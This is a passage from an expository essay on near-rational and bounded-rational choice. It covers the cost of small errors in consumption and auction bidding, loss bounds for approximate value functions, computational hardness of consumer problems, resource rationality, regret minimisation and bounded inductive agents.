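Akerlof and Yellen applied the idea to firms that leave their prices and wages unchanged when the money supply changes. Each firm gives up little profit, but together they can cause a noticeable change in output and employment. How far such errors spread depends on how sensible agents respond. If a firm does best by keeping its price near its rivals' prices, and a few firms don't adjust, the rest will adjust less too. In other markets, sensible agents offset part of the effect by doing the opposite of those who err.

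### What consumers lose by ignoring the theory

According to the permanent income theory, people base their spending on what they expect to earn in the long run, so they should change it when they hear about a pay rise rather than when the money arrives. In *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, Cochrane (1989) calculated what a consumer would lose by spending her current income each period instead. In the settings that economists had used to test the theory, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 per quarter.

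The loss is so small because total income in an economy doesn't fluctuate much. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility should spend $3,000 every quarter, but spends 1% too much in half the quarters and 1% too little in the others. This costs her about 15 cents a quarter. Tests that reject the theory because people adjust their spending a few months late are therefore rejecting it because of delays that cost people almost nothing. Cochrane proposes treating the range of behaviour with trivial costs as "economic standard errors" around a theory's predictions.

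Individual incomes vary much more than average income. If the same consumer were off by 20% instead of 1%, she would lose about $61 a quarter, roughly 400 times as much. Caballero (1992) notes in *Near-Rationality, Heterogeneity and Aggregate Consumption* that Cochrane's argument therefore need not hold for individuals. He modelled consumers who leave their spending unchanged until it is far enough from the ideal. The model reproduced the late adjustment in American data, and each consumer's estimated loss was still small.

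More recent evidence comes from Alaska, which pays its residents a large, well-publicised dividend every year. Since they know it is coming, they should hardly change their spending when it arrives. *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Kueng, 2018) found that they spent an average of 25% of the dividend on services and non-durable goods within three months. Households with high incomes and plenty of savings spent more than 50%, so a shortage of cash can't be the reason. But the dividend was a smaller part of their income, and the loss from spending it this way came to less than 0.1% of wealth for rich and poor alike. People seem to make the largest mistakes, relative to the payment, when those mistakes cost them least.

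### Flat payoffs in experiments

If errors cost almost nothing, an experiment may reveal little about whether people maximise. The best-known dispute about this concerns first-price auctions, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Suppose four bidders each value the item at a random amount between $0 and $10 and know only their own values. If they care only about expected profit, they all bid 75% of their values in equilibrium, but people in experiments usually bid more.

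Harrison (1989) argued in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* that researchers should judge a bid by the expected profit it costs the bidder, not by its distance from the predicted bid. By this standard, he argued, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple theory. In the example, a bidder who values the item at $5 should bid $3.75. Bidding $4.00 costs her about half a cent on average, and bidding $4.25 costs her 2 cents.

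Harrison had criticised experiments by Cox, Smith and Walker, who replied in a comment with the same title (1992) that he had looked only at median losses. A median bid rarely wins, so changing it makes little difference. In the example, the bidder with a value of $5 wins one time in eight. A bidder with a value of $9 who bids 50 cents too much loses 6 cents, three times what the $5 bidder loses by the same mistake. They also pointed out that in one experiment with five bidders and 20 auctions, the participants earned $42.30, while risk-neutral bidding would have earned them $119.28.

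That comparison overstates what a bidder could gain by changing her own bids, because most of her loss comes from the other bidders' high bids, just as most of each pear grower's loss came from the other growers' errors. If all four bidders in the example bid 85% of their values instead of 75%, each earns 20 cents less per auction on average. If only one of them went back to 75%, she would recover about 4 cents.

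The stronger reply is that people kept overbidding in experiments, reported by Cox and colleagues, that multiplied the payoffs by up to 20. Their bids did not move towards the risk-neutral prediction. Grimm and Engelmann (2004), in *Overbidding in First Price Private Value Auctions Revisited*, describe another objection, from Daniel Friedman. In most of these experiments, bidding slightly too little costs about as much as bidding slightly too much, so indifference to small losses should produce errors in both directions. Flat payoffs therefore don't explain why people have a habit of overbidding, though they may explain why people don't correct it.

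Risk aversion, the explanation Cox and colleagues favoured, also has problems. People overbid in second-price auctions too, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and risk aversion gives no reason to bid more than one's value. Grimm and Engelmann auctioned two identical items to pairs of bidders, each of whom placed two bids, and 58% of the lower bids were below the risk-neutral prediction. A risk-averse bidder should have placed both bids above it.

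Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, extends the critique to Allais's problems. An expected utility maximiser who is indifferent between the options in both problems could toss a coin each time, and would then violate independence half the time without losing any expected utility. In an experiment by John Conlisk with imaginary prizes in the millions, 50.4% of 236 students violated independence. But coin tosses would produce both kinds of violation equally often, and about 87% of the students' violations were the kind Allais described.

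With real prizes of $5 and $25, Conlisk found violations in only 3 of 53 cases. Violations were almost as rare in a practice round with the same small prizes but no payment, so the size of the prizes may have mattered more than whether they were real. In Harrison's version, the violation rate was 35% with imaginary payoffs, 15% with real money and 5% with lottery tickets that controlled for attitudes to risk. Each group had 20 people, so the last two rates differ by only two people.

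### Kinks, cliffs and opponents

The argument that small errors cause little loss requires utility to have a smooth peak. If a shopper wants equal amounts of two goods and has no use for a surplus of either, like left and right shoes, her utility has a kink at the best choice. At equal prices, spending 55% of her budget on left shoes is equivalent to losing 10% of her income, and spending 60% is equivalent to losing 20%. Her loss grows in proportion to the error, and at 60% it is ten times the 2% that the other shopper lost.

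A small error can do even more damage when the outcome is all-or-nothing. A traveller who reaches the gate five minutes before it closes has wasted five minutes, but one who arrives five minutes late has missed her flight. Suppose her arrival time is off by up to ten minutes in either direction, with every error equally likely. If she aims for the exact closing time, she misses half her flights. If she aims to arrive ten minutes early, she never misses one, and she waits ten minutes on average. An agent that knows how large its errors can be can leave a margin like this, so all-or-nothing outcomes are most dangerous to agents that don't know how inaccurate they are.

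An opponent can also turn a harmless error into a costly one. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they don't. A player who shows heads 55% of the time loses nothing on average to an opponent who chooses evenly. Once the opponent notices the pattern, she can win an average of 10 cents per round, or $100 over 1,000 rounds. The player has some protection because a bias this small takes about 400 rounds to stand out clearly from chance.

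A money pump works the same way, with a trader repeating one profitable cycle. Firms that deal with many people have more reason to look for such patterns than any one customer has to correct them. If a million customers each lose 50 cents a year through the same habit, few will find it worth changing, but a company that exploits it could gain $500,000 a year.

### Long sequences of decisions

Errors can also accumulate when each decision affects the next. Economists and computer scientists model this as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which brings an immediate payoff and leads to a new state, which may be partly random. The agent wants to maximise the sum of its payoffs, where a payoff t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Let V*(x) be the largest expected sum it can achieve starting from state x.

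An agent that knew V* could choose perfectly by looking one step ahead and picking the action with the highest

immediate payoff + γ × (expected V* of the next state).

Real agents have only estimates of V*. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if every estimate is within ε of the truth, an agent that chooses this way loses at most

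2γε/(1 − γ)

compared with an ideal agent. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 18ε, and with γ = 0.99 it is 198ε.

The proof starts from the fact that if two functions are close, maximising one nearly maximises the other. The agent may overrate by ε the state its chosen action leads to, and underrate by ε the state the best action leads to. Both errors are about the next state, whose value is discounted by γ, so one wrong choice loses at most 2γε if the agent acts ideally afterwards. But it may err again at the next step. If L is its largest possible loss from any state, then L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

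A simple example comes very close to the bound. A woman pays $1.97 a day for a storage locker she doesn't need, and she could cancel at any time for free. The true value of her future is 0 whether or not she has the locker tomorrow, if she acts sensibly from then on. But she thinks that having it tomorrow is worth $1 and that not having it is worth −$1. With γ = 0.99, keeping it seems worth −1.97 + 0.99 = −$0.98 and cancelling seems worth −$0.99, so she keeps it. She makes the same calculation every day and loses a discounted total of $197, although each of her estimates is off by only $1.

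Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens across realistic problems. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) describe the bound as quite likely loose, and the example suggests why. To reach the bound, the agent must indefinitely make errors of nearly the maximum size, in opposite directions, about the two options it is comparing. The true gap between those options must also be just small enough for the errors to hide it. If the locker cost $1.99 a day, the woman would cancel at once and lose nothing. If it cost 50 cents, she would keep it but lose only $50.

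The loss also depends on whether the errors persist. Suppose each of her two estimates is too high or too low by $1 at random, and she forms new ones every morning. She keeps the $1.97 locker only on mornings when she overrates having it and underrates not having it, which happens a quarter of the time. On any other morning she cancels for good. Her expected loss falls from $197 to about 65 cents, so a bounded agent with a fixed error loses 300 times as much here as a noisy agent with errors of the same size.

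Noise is more dangerous when it can cause a mistake that can't be undone. An agent with a 1% chance each day of signing a ruinous contract has a 63% chance of signing one within 100 days.

In practice, an agent can't calculate ε because that requires knowing V*, but it can update its estimates by looking one step ahead and see how much they change. If none changes by more than c, then ε is at most c/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the bound gives 2γc/(1 − γ)², or 19,800c when γ = 0.99. The woman's estimates change by up to $1.98, so this check guarantees only that she loses no more than about $39,000.

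Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss does not always mean the agent nearly succeeded. Suppose its only aim is to reach a goal worth $100 that is 50 steps away. If γ = 0.8, the goal is worth about a seventh of a cent at the start, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

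## How near can an agent with limited computing get?

The woman with the storage locker chose badly because her estimates were wrong. An agent whose estimates are all correct can still choose badly if finding the best option takes more computing than it has.

Suppose a shopper with a fixed budget can buy either one or none of each of n goods. Each good adds a known value to her bundle, and unspent money is worth nothing to her. Finding the most valuable bundle she can afford is called the knapsack problem. With 100 goods there are about 10³⁰ bundles, far too many to check one by one.

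Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) point out in *The complexity of the consumer problem* that a huge number of options doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A satnav, for example, finds the shortest route without trying every route. The knapsack problem is hard because it is NP-hard, as is computing some of the consistency indices. This means that a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every yes-or-no problem whose solutions are quick to check. (A method is quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.) Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for the knapsack problem, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

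Gilboa and colleagues show that even a very simple shopping problem is NP-hard. A consumer wants gadgets that together make calls, send email, play music and so on, and asks whether any combination within her budget covers the whole list. In another of their examples, John spends about $3 every morning on coffee and a newspaper and thinks he can't afford a car at $99 a month. Mary points out that he could if he gave up the coffee and the newspaper, and he buys the car. She pointed out a bundle he had overlooked, without telling him any new facts. Because such bundles are hard to find but easy to check, Gilboa and colleagues expect households to copy each other's purchases.

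The problem behind John's oversight was easy, since he only had to compare two things. NP-hardness explains why he would still make some oversights of this kind however careful he was.

### How close a fast method can come

NP-hardness rules out a quick method that finds the exact best bundle in every case (if P ≠ NP), but a shopper with a knapsack problem can get as close to the best as she likes. One method goes through the goods one at a time and keeps a table of the cheapest way to reach each total value. This is quick if the values are small whole numbers, but each extra digit in the values makes the table ten times longer.

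The solution is to round the values. Suppose she can afford any one of the n goods on its own, and the most valuable is worth V. She rounds each value down to the nearest multiple of εV/n and finds the bundle with the highest total rounded value. Rounding lowers the value of any bundle by at most εV, and the best bundle is worth at least V, so she gets at least 1 − ε of the best possible value. The method takes roughly n³/ε steps. For 100 goods and a loss of at most 1%, that is about 100 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

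In other problems, there is a ceiling on how near the agent can get. Suppose someone can subscribe to k streaming services and wants as many films as possible. Returns diminish, because the more films she already has, the fewer a new service adds. A natural method is to keep picking the service that adds the most films. Let services A and B have 100 films each, with none in common, and C have 51 films from each. If she can have two services, she picks C first, for 102 films, and then A or B, which adds 49. She gets 151 films, while A and B would have given her 200.

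George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this method always gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. At any point, adding the best k services would close the gap between her total and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those services would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap, which is below 1/e. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that no quick method can guarantee a larger share for every k unless P = NP. This limit is for the worst case, and the method often does better.

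### When an approximation breaks the axioms

A shopper who uses a quick rule can contradict herself even though her values never change. Suppose she has $10. Good A costs $6 and is worth 9 to her, while B and C cost $5 each and are worth 7 each. She buys goods in order of value per dollar, as long as she can afford them. A is worth 1.5 per dollar and the others 1.4, so she buys A and can't afford anything else. She gets a value of 9, when buying B and C would have given her 14.

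If the price of A rises to $8, A gives only about 1.1 units of utility per dollar, so she buys B and C instead and gets 14 units. The price rise has made her better off, which could never happen to an ideal shopper. She could have afforded either bundle at both prices but chose a different one each time, so no utility function that ranks one bundle above the other explains both choices.

This conclusion depends on unspent money being worthless. Otherwise she might consistently prefer A with $4 in change to B and C, and B and C to A with $2 in change. A utility function that ranks the two bundles equally would also fit her choices, but it would not explain why she made them.

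If we measure affordability by her whole budget, this is another borderline violation, because B and C cost exactly $10 in the first problem. Her CCEI is therefore 1, a perfect score, even though she gave up 36% of the available value.

She can do much worse than this. If a $1 good is worth 2 and a $10 good is worth 19, she buys the first and can no longer afford the second. She can limit the loss by taking either the bundle the rule produces or the most valuable single good she can afford, whichever is worth more. This guarantees at least half of the best value. If she could buy fractions of goods, she would do best by buying in order of value per dollar and taking only part of the first good that didn't fit. That whole good and the ones before it are therefore together worth at least as much as the best bundle of whole goods, so either that good alone or the ones before it must be worth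 at least half as much as the best bundle.

Some approximations still produce consistent choices. If the shopper uses the rounding method, always rounds to the same multiples and breaks ties in a fixed way, she exactly maximises a utility function close to her own, so her choices never contradict each other.

### Can choices reveal that someone solved a hard problem?

Economists usually claim only that people choose as if they maximised utility, so they may not need to assume that anyone solves NP-hard problems. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* that if any utility function explains a set of purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise. A researcher who looks only at purchases can therefore never show that a consumer must have solved a hard problem.

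The result also holds for indivisible goods, according to the slides of a talk by Echenique (2013), *Complexity*, which give the following method. We rank the baskets that the shopper bought in an order that agrees with all the preferences her purchases reveal. Given new prices and a new budget, we find the highest-ranked of these baskets that she could afford, and spend any money left over on the goods in a fixed order. This procedure reproduces all her past purchases, and its choices are always consistent with one another. It needs a list of those purchases, and Echenique reports that this can't be avoided and that, in the worst case, the memory and time required grow with the number of purchases.

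But the theorem applies only to purchases that some utility function explains. No utility function explains the purchases of the shopper who buys by value per dollar, so limits on computing can still show up in the data as violations. The theorem also doesn't imply that the easy function describes what the consumer wants. If we know independently that A is worth 9 to her and that B and C are worth 7 each, we can see that she missed the best bundle, however well another function fits her choices.

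### What speed requires of an expected utility maximiser

Limits on computing matter much more if we require the agent to maximise expected utility. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, considers an agent that makes many choices at once, such as which version of each of n investments to hold. The agent cares about the whole list of payoffs, x₁ to xₙ. Its choices are tractable if some algorithm can make them quickly, in the sense used above, on every menu.

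Suppose the agent treats all the investments alike and always maximises the expected value of some utility function u. Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, its choices can be tractable only if

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + ... + f(xₙ).

Such an agent can make each choice without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If it cares only about its total income, it must also be neutral towards risk.

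An agent that doesn't treat all its choices alike can take some connections between them into account, if there are not too many. In Camara's example, someone has to choose a home, sunscreen and a winter coat. For each possible location, she can decide on the sunscreen and the coat separately, and then she can choose the location.

This result is consistent with that of Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, who allow any utility function and so can always find one that is easy to maximise. Expected utility leaves less freedom in choosing the function. Suppose an investor would rather have a coin flip decide which of two investments pays $1 than have it decide whether both pay or neither does. Under the formula above, the two options have the same expected utility. So if she treats all investments alike and maximises expected utility, this preference alone shows that no quick algorithm could make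 her choices on every menu.

Narrow bracketing can greatly reduce an agent's expected utility. Suppose 100 teams are equally likely to win a tournament, and an investor wants to maximise the expected square root of her winnings. She gets 100 free tickets, each with a different team's number. For each ticket, she can choose whether it pays $100 if that team wins or $101 if team 1 wins. A narrow bracketer considers each ticket separately and always chooses the $101, since every team has the same chance. This gives her a 1% chance of $10,100, for an expected square root of about 1. Spreading her bets across all the teams would guarantee her at least $100, for an expected square root of about 10.

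For a large class of objectives that includes this one, Camara proves that no tractable agent that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible payoff. Its guaranteed share shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows. (This requires a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.)

An agent that gives up the axioms can guarantee half the utility of an ideal agent. It makes its choices in order, taking the earlier ones into account and assuming that the later ones will pay nothing. In the tournament, it uses the first ticket to take the $101 on team 1. For the second ticket, another $101 on team 1 would raise the square root of its winnings by about 4 if team 1 won, while $100 on team 2 would raise it by 10 if team 2 won, so the agent picks team 2. It goes on to spread all its bets. This agent violates the continuity axiom because no gain on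 a later choice, however large, can make up for a loss on an earlier one.

An agent could also compute both the narrow bracketer's answer and this one, then choose whichever is better by its true objective. It would never do worse than the narrow bracketer, although no single utility function would explain its choices. Camara calls this conflict a choice trilemma because, for many objectives, an agent can have any two of speed, a guaranteed share of the best payoff, and consistency with expected utility, but not all three.

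Some economists object that NP-hardness is about the worst case, which may be rare. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, imagines an algorithm that needs a minute for 99% of menus and a year for the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, settle for a suboptimal choice. Camara grants that this may be perfectly reasonable but replies that it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. I think this reply is right, but it limits what the theorem tells us, because an agent can fail the definition and still choose optimally on nearly every menu it meets.

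People do often bracket narrowly. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested this with portfolios, sharing money and shopping. Depending on the experiment, 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0–15% made choices consistent with considering all their decisions together. After adjusting for how precise each model's predictions were, they classified 73% of participants as narrow bracketers. This fits Camara's prediction but is weak evidence that computational limits are the cause, because problems small enough for an experiment are usually easy for a computer. Perhaps people carry over a habit that helps them with larger problems.

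### Judging the program instead of the choice

A reasonable standard should not demand exact maximisation from an agent that cannot achieve it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes judging the program that makes the choices. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. By this standard, a chess program that finds a decent move in time is better than one that finds the best move after its clock has run out.

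If a machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them must meet the standard. But the designer has to find that program, which may be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, which a program meets if it would do as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to the human mind. A mental shortcut is resource-rational if, among all those that the brain can carry out, it has the highest

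expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and effort.

Suppose our shopper needs 3 seconds to compare the value per dollar of A, B and C, and 8 seconds to check all eight bundles. At the original prices, checking every bundle takes 5 seconds longer and gains her 5 units of value, so it is worthwhile only if she values a second of her time at less than 1 unit. With ten more goods on sale, there would be 8,192 bundles. If checking them all still gained her 5 units, it would be worthwhile only if she valued a second at less than about 0.0006 units.

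She doesn't have to make this calculation herself. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have already given people good shortcuts for most decisions. They don't claim that people are perfectly resource-rational, and some of the evidence they review suggests that people aren't. For example, when people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, they gather more information than would maximise their rewards per second.

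Colombo (2020) finds resource rationality convincing as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people should think. Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely clear which they intend. They call bounded optimality "a realistic normative standard", but later describe resource rationality as "a methodological device" rather than a new standard for assessing people's judgments.

The method has a weakness as evidence that people choose well, because researchers respond to a failed prediction by revising their assumptions about the mind's abilities and costs and trying again. As with the entropy costs discussed earlier, almost any behaviour will look optimal under some set of costs. The evidence is much stronger when researchers measure the costs separately.

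### Low regret

Another standard compares the agent with a fixed set of N rules. Suppose the agent makes T decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and learns after each one how much every rule would have lost. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single rule that would have lost the least over all T decisions.

A standard method called Hedge follows rule i with a probability proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the rule's total loss so far. This is logit choice with past results in place of utilities. Whatever the losses turn out to be, the agent's expected regret is at most

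(log N)/η + ηT/8.

To see why, let W be the sum of exp(−ηLᵢ) over all the rules, which starts at N. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 implies that a decision with an expected loss of ℓ lowers log W by at least ηℓ − η²/8. If the agent's total expected loss is L, then log W ends at or below log N − ηL + η²T/8. But W includes the best rule's term, so log W can't end below −ηL*, where L* is that rule's total loss. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives the bound on L − L*.

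The best choice of η makes the bound √(T log N / 2). With ten rules and 1,000 decisions, the agent loses at most 34 more than the best rule, or 0.034 per decision. With 100,000 decisions and η reset to match, the bound falls to 0.0034 per decision. Increasing the number of rules from ten to 1,000 raises the total bound for 1,000 decisions only from 34 to 59.

However, low regret only means that the agent does about as well as the best rule in the set. If the only rule in the set is to buy by value per dollar, the shopper has no regret even when she gets 9 out of a possible 14.

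### Learning which promises to believe

Regret can also be misleading when the environment predicts what the agent will do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and an option that gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain reward on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the second option therefore always gets 0.

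An agent that always takes the sure 0.5 earns as much as possible, but its regret is 0.5 per round because the other option would have paid 1 each time. Alternating between the two options lowers regret to 0.25 per round, the least any agent can achieve in the long run without randomising, but it also halves the agent's earnings to 0.25 per round.

The ideal agent cannot solve this problem either. If it could work out every logical consequence of what it knows, it would know which option it was about to take, and would then prefer the other one.

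Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard that avoids asking what the other option would have paid. The agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and estimates its reward each time. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

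- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. An ideal agent would calculate the digit, but this one can't. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The agent would always receive what was promised, so its estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is enough to meet this promise or any other below 0.5. In the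 limit, the estimate must therefore be at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn that much, which requires nearly always taking the bet when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5.

An agent can meet this standard by running an auction among hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis an account and enters a bid for it equal to the reward it predicts, or to the account balance if that is lower. The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest bid, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward received. Hypotheses that overestimate the reward run out of money, but the agent adds small allowances to their accounts so that it can test them again from time to time.

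This agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases. If one option always guarantees a certain reward, and quick hypotheses can identify that option and calculate the guaranteed amount, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. In the problem with the sure 0.5, it learns to take the 0.5 nearly every time.

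Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. By contrast, agents that minimise regret learn to betray each other. The theory shows only that cooperation is possible, because the agents can also settle on many other patterns of play.

The main weakness of this standard is that it applies only in the long run, so an agent can meet it and still make absurd choices for the first billion rounds. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis i gets an allowance of 1/(t·i²) in round t. The allowances in the first million rounds add up to about 24, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most 24 in total. But if the winning bid is always 0.5, the thousandth hypothesis won't have enough allowance for its first test until about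 round e^500,000, even if its advice is excellent. Replacing t with √t in the schedule reduces the wait to about 60 billion rounds.
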